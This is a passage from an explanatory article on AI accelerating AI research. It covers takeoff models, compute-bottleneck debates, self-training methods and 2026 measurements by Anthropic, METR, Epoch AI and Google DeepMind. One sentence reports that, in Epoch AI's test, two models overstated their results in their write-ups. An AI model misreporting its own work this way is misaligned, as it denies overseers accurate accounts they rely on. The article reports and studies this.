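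One of Davidson's reasons for expecting a short takeoff was that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees could not do even a fifth of our work, AI may need only a small improvement to go from doing some of it to doing all of it. One reason to expect a longer takeoff is that people may have already automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that bring us nowhere near automating the rest. The chance of a short takeoff also depends heavily on how much computation it would take to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median guess was 10<sup>36</sup> operations. If it took 10<sup>31</sup>, the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year would rise from 25% to 40%.

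Davidson thought the AI of early 2023 could not readily automate even 1% of the economy's tasks. Woodside's examples therefore predate takeoff as Davidson defined it, in a period when both the fast and slow versions of his model show only small effects.

### Forethought's three loops

Two years later, Davidson and others at Forethought, a research organisation, looked at what would happen once AI had automated all the work of improving AI. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, training methods and data. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more of them. Of Woodside's examples, Copilot and architecture search belong to the software loop, and AlphaChip and PrefixRL belong to the chip-technology loop. None of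 his examples involved AI building chip factories.

For each loop, Forethought estimates how many times output doubles when the total input so far doubles. It calls this number *r*, the same letter used for the feedback multiplier, but the two are different, so "returns" is a safer name. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. That adds 2 units, so input grows by 1%. If 400 units of input produce 40 of output, input still grows by 1%. If the 400 units produce 80, input grows by 2%, and progress is accelerating. When returns are below one, progress continues but slows, whereas a feedback multiplier below one limits the total gain.

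| Loop | Estimated returns | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The case for chip production is the simplest. If robots can do all the work, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design pushes returns above one. The software estimate is much less certain. Past efficiency gains imply returns of about 1.4 for image recognition, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for computer chess. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown, and found that software has probably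 improved faster. After allowing for limits on experiments, they thought returns could reasonably be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* concludes that if the software loop did accelerate, AI progress over one year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been recently, and potentially more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

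All of these odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They are also conditional on AI already doing all the research, so we can't use them to judge whether the loop of 2022, in which people did nearly everything, was close to sustaining itself.

### Bottlenecks in compute and experiments

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the main case against a software-driven explosion in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They think such an explosion would be about as likely as not if research depended only on researchers' effort, but it also depends on experiments, which need chips. Of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter. If so, adding many AI researchers without adding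 chips would soon leave them waiting for results.

Erdil and Barnett also argue from history. They say that software libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, coding tools based on language models have automated significant parts of research, with "rather marginal" benefits. Supporters of slow takeoff saw the small gains on Woodside's list as the beginning of larger ones. Erdil and Barnett treat such gains as evidence that the tasks nobody has automated limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen in AI research itself. Suppose training a model needs two processes that cost one unit each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from 2 to 1.1, and making it free only cuts the total to 1, so AI progress would speed up for a while and then stall.

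The historical argument is not strong evidence against an explosion. Davidson's model also predicts modest gains from partial automation, and a factor of 1.3 would be easy to miss in a field that was already growing quickly. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that all the evidence is low quality.

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which puts the objection into a standard economic formula:

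*Y* = [*αK*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *α*)*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>.

Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is computing power, *L* is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and *α* sets how much *K* and *L* each count. *ρ* measures how easily one can replace the other. When *ρ* is negative, even unlimited thinking cannot make up for fixed computing power. With *K* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, the speed can never exceed 2<sup>−1/*ρ*</sup> times today's. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing that corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4, which caps progress at about 6 times its present speed. A small error in *ρ* would change the cap greatly, since a *ρ* of −0.2 gives a cap of 32 and −0.1 gives 1,024.

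Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Better algorithms would let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't allow more of those. But Davidson points out that the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed.

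He still took the objection seriously. He defined a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware, and put the chance of one at 10% to 40%. He wasn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagreed about the conclusion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed with the relative cost of the two. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above one if researchers can easily replace computing power and below one if they can't. When they counted all research compute, the estimate was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they counted only how many experiments a company could run at the size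 of its largest models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies a severe bottleneck. The answer therefore depends on which experiments matter, and Davidson and the sceptics disagree about that. Whitfill and Wu also had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

Later in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that accounting for computing power lowers the estimated returns to software research about threefold, to below one. They proposed testing this directly, for example by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets.

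Estimates have stayed close to even odds since then. In the model from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an explosion requires AI both to take over a growing share of research tasks and to do more research with each unit of computing power. The returns on the first are probably high enough, at 3.45 (95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22). The returns on the second are 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), almost exactly at the threshold, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, which is the bottleneck that worries Erdil and Barnett. Including it would probably lower the 49% figure.

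## The longer list and the measurements that followed, December 2022 to December 2026

Woodside kept adding to the spreadsheet, and on 30 December 2022 he posted eleven entries for the year in *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*. Two of them, NVIDIA's circuits and Google's compiler work, had already been in the July post. Six of the other nine were of a new kind, in which researchers used a language model to improve a language model, for example by having it write training data or point out flaws in another model's answers. Woodside wrote that this had become "pretty common" and would probably continue.

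He also noticed how many of the papers came from Google, which contributed to five of the eleven, not counting DeepMind's. He wrote that Google may not have declared that it was aiming for human-level AI, but that it seemed important not to ignore the company. A reader replied that published papers were only a fraction of what was happening and probably lagged behind it.

### Training on a model's own answers

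The September 2022 entry, from Google and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, is a good example of the new kind. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues gave PaLM, a large Google language model, reasoning questions without the answers. PaLM tried each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning, with some randomness so that the attempts differed. Huang and colleagues treated the most common final answer to each question as correct, discarded the attempts that reached a different answer, and trained PaLM on the rest.

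On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PaLM's score rose from 56.5% to 73.5% with a single attempt and from 74.4% to 82.1% with a majority vote over many attempts. The first gain mostly means that PaLM learned to do in one attempt what it could already do by voting. The second is more impressive because the trained model beat the vote that had produced its training data. On three other reasoning tests, the scores with voting rose by 4.4 to 4.8 points. The method works because correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones, but if PaLM makes the same mistake most of the time, it learns that mistake.

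Two December entries used language models to produce training data. For Self-Instruct, researchers from several universities started with 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 write about 52,000 more instructions. They then trained GPT-3 on the filtered results to follow instructions better. Anthropic had a language model judge which of two answers better fitted a written set of principles, in place of human judgements about which was less harmful.

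Training on model-written data is now routine. DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, partly on about 600,000 pieces of reasoning written by an earlier version. Developers often check the answers against known solutions or by running code, which is safer than choosing the answer a model gives most often.

### Thirty-nine entries

By 2 October 2023 the list had grown to 39 entries, in a table on a Center for AI Safety website. Woodside warned that the list was not exhaustive, since AI improves AI in many subfields and the contributors could not review every recent paper. Nine of the ten latest entries involved language models. In one of them, GPT-4 did neural architecture search. Zoph and Le had needed a specially trained controller to do this in 2016.

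The growth from seven entries to 39 probably came partly from more people looking for examples. People other than Woodside had submitted seven of the eleven entries in the December post, and some of those papers were older than the July post. By October 2023 the table credited 13 contributors besides him.

### How much of the work people still do

Woodside had predicted that people would become less involved in developing AI. In 2023 the evidence was mostly anecdotal. For example, Ajeya Cotra mentioned on the blog Planned Obsolescence a researcher who put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down. In 2026, Anthropic published internal figures in *When AI builds itself*. As of May 2026, its language model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code in February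 2025.

This is strong evidence about who writes the code, but engineers still direct the work and review it. The report's other well-known figure is harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), a securities filing later put code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but it is hard to believe that engineers became over five times as productive in one quarter.

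Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how writing eight times as much code affects research output. If each line is worth as much as it was before 2025, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about the value of a line most needs testing.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Anthropic itself expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers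 can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Outside critics were even less impressed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that the code figures showed a helpful technology, not "a great leap". The magazine also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before it published the report. The filing is a reason to want outside checks on the figures, but it doesn't make them wrong.

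The most direct evidence on Woodside's prediction is from September 2026, when Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful. The rise is more convincing, if Anthropic rated both months the same way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from the company's data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the extrapolation relies on only six months of data, and Claude presumably took over the easiest work first.

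### Whether AI can choose what to try

The work left to people is largely deciding what to do. Anthropic tested Claude's ability to do this on 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. Suggestions from the best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

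These results show that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than researchers, since Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Results on longer projects varied widely with the baseline the agents had to beat. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem, how to get a strong model to learn well from a weaker supervisor. The score was the percentage recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring,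 and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

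Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic's agents had to beat two people working for a week, while Epoch AI's had to match one of the field's recent successes. The Epoch AI result shows that, on this task, the models could not replace the people who found the method. It is not evidence that the models are useless for research, since most researchers would also fail to match a particular recent success on demand. The result also covers only one task and does not measure how much faster those people would have worked with AI's help.

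### Whether progress has sped up

If AI takes over work that was never holding progress back, people can become less involved without progress getting faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to measure how much AI itself has sped up progress.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been from March 2024 to October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

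The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers did.

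Anthropic's unreleased internal models make it much harder to defend the view that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace. As Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could argue this.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI's extra help accounts for 0.8 of the 2, or 40% of current progress. The 80% figure is the least certain part of the assessment, because METR compared one company before and after a date, with no similar company that did not use AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures that seemed to coincide with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at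 length before they answer.

Readers cannot check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The reader who warned in 2022 that published work was only a fraction of the whole was right, and the problem is now worse. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

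Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks too.

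### What a doubling would require

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

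Finding better algorithms also takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now work as if they had ten days for every actual day, and Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

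This depends heavily on the formula. The square root allows labour to replace computing power fairly easily. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion cite a harsher estimate from manufacturing, a *ρ* of −0.4, under which making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take about 11 times the labour instead of about 6. So if computing power is a severe bottleneck, either AI is helping researchers even more than Cotra thinks, or less of the acceleration comes from AI. The staff reports are not enough to tell which, because they have the same weakness as the March survey.

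Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the one measured change of pace will be followed by more. METR's data cover only one year since that change, too short a time to show whether the pace is still rising.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read, and called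 it plausible that the company had already passed a factor of two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Cotra thought the evidence METR published showed that the threshold had already been crossed.

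Measuring the next change will be harder because benchmarks are running out of questions that models cannot answer. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

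A month before METR's assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google's own laboratory. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

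The two results are compatible, since they concern different companies and use different indexes. Anthropic may have handed work to AI faster. But AI was writing most of the code at both companies and only one appeared to speed up, which is a good reason not to infer faster progress from the share of code that AI writes.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International covered the remarks in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). His claim and the October report could both be true despite their apparent conflict. AI's growing help may only have kept the pace steady, or the situation may have changed in the weeks between. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the steady index in October remains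 the better evidence about Google DeepMind's pace.
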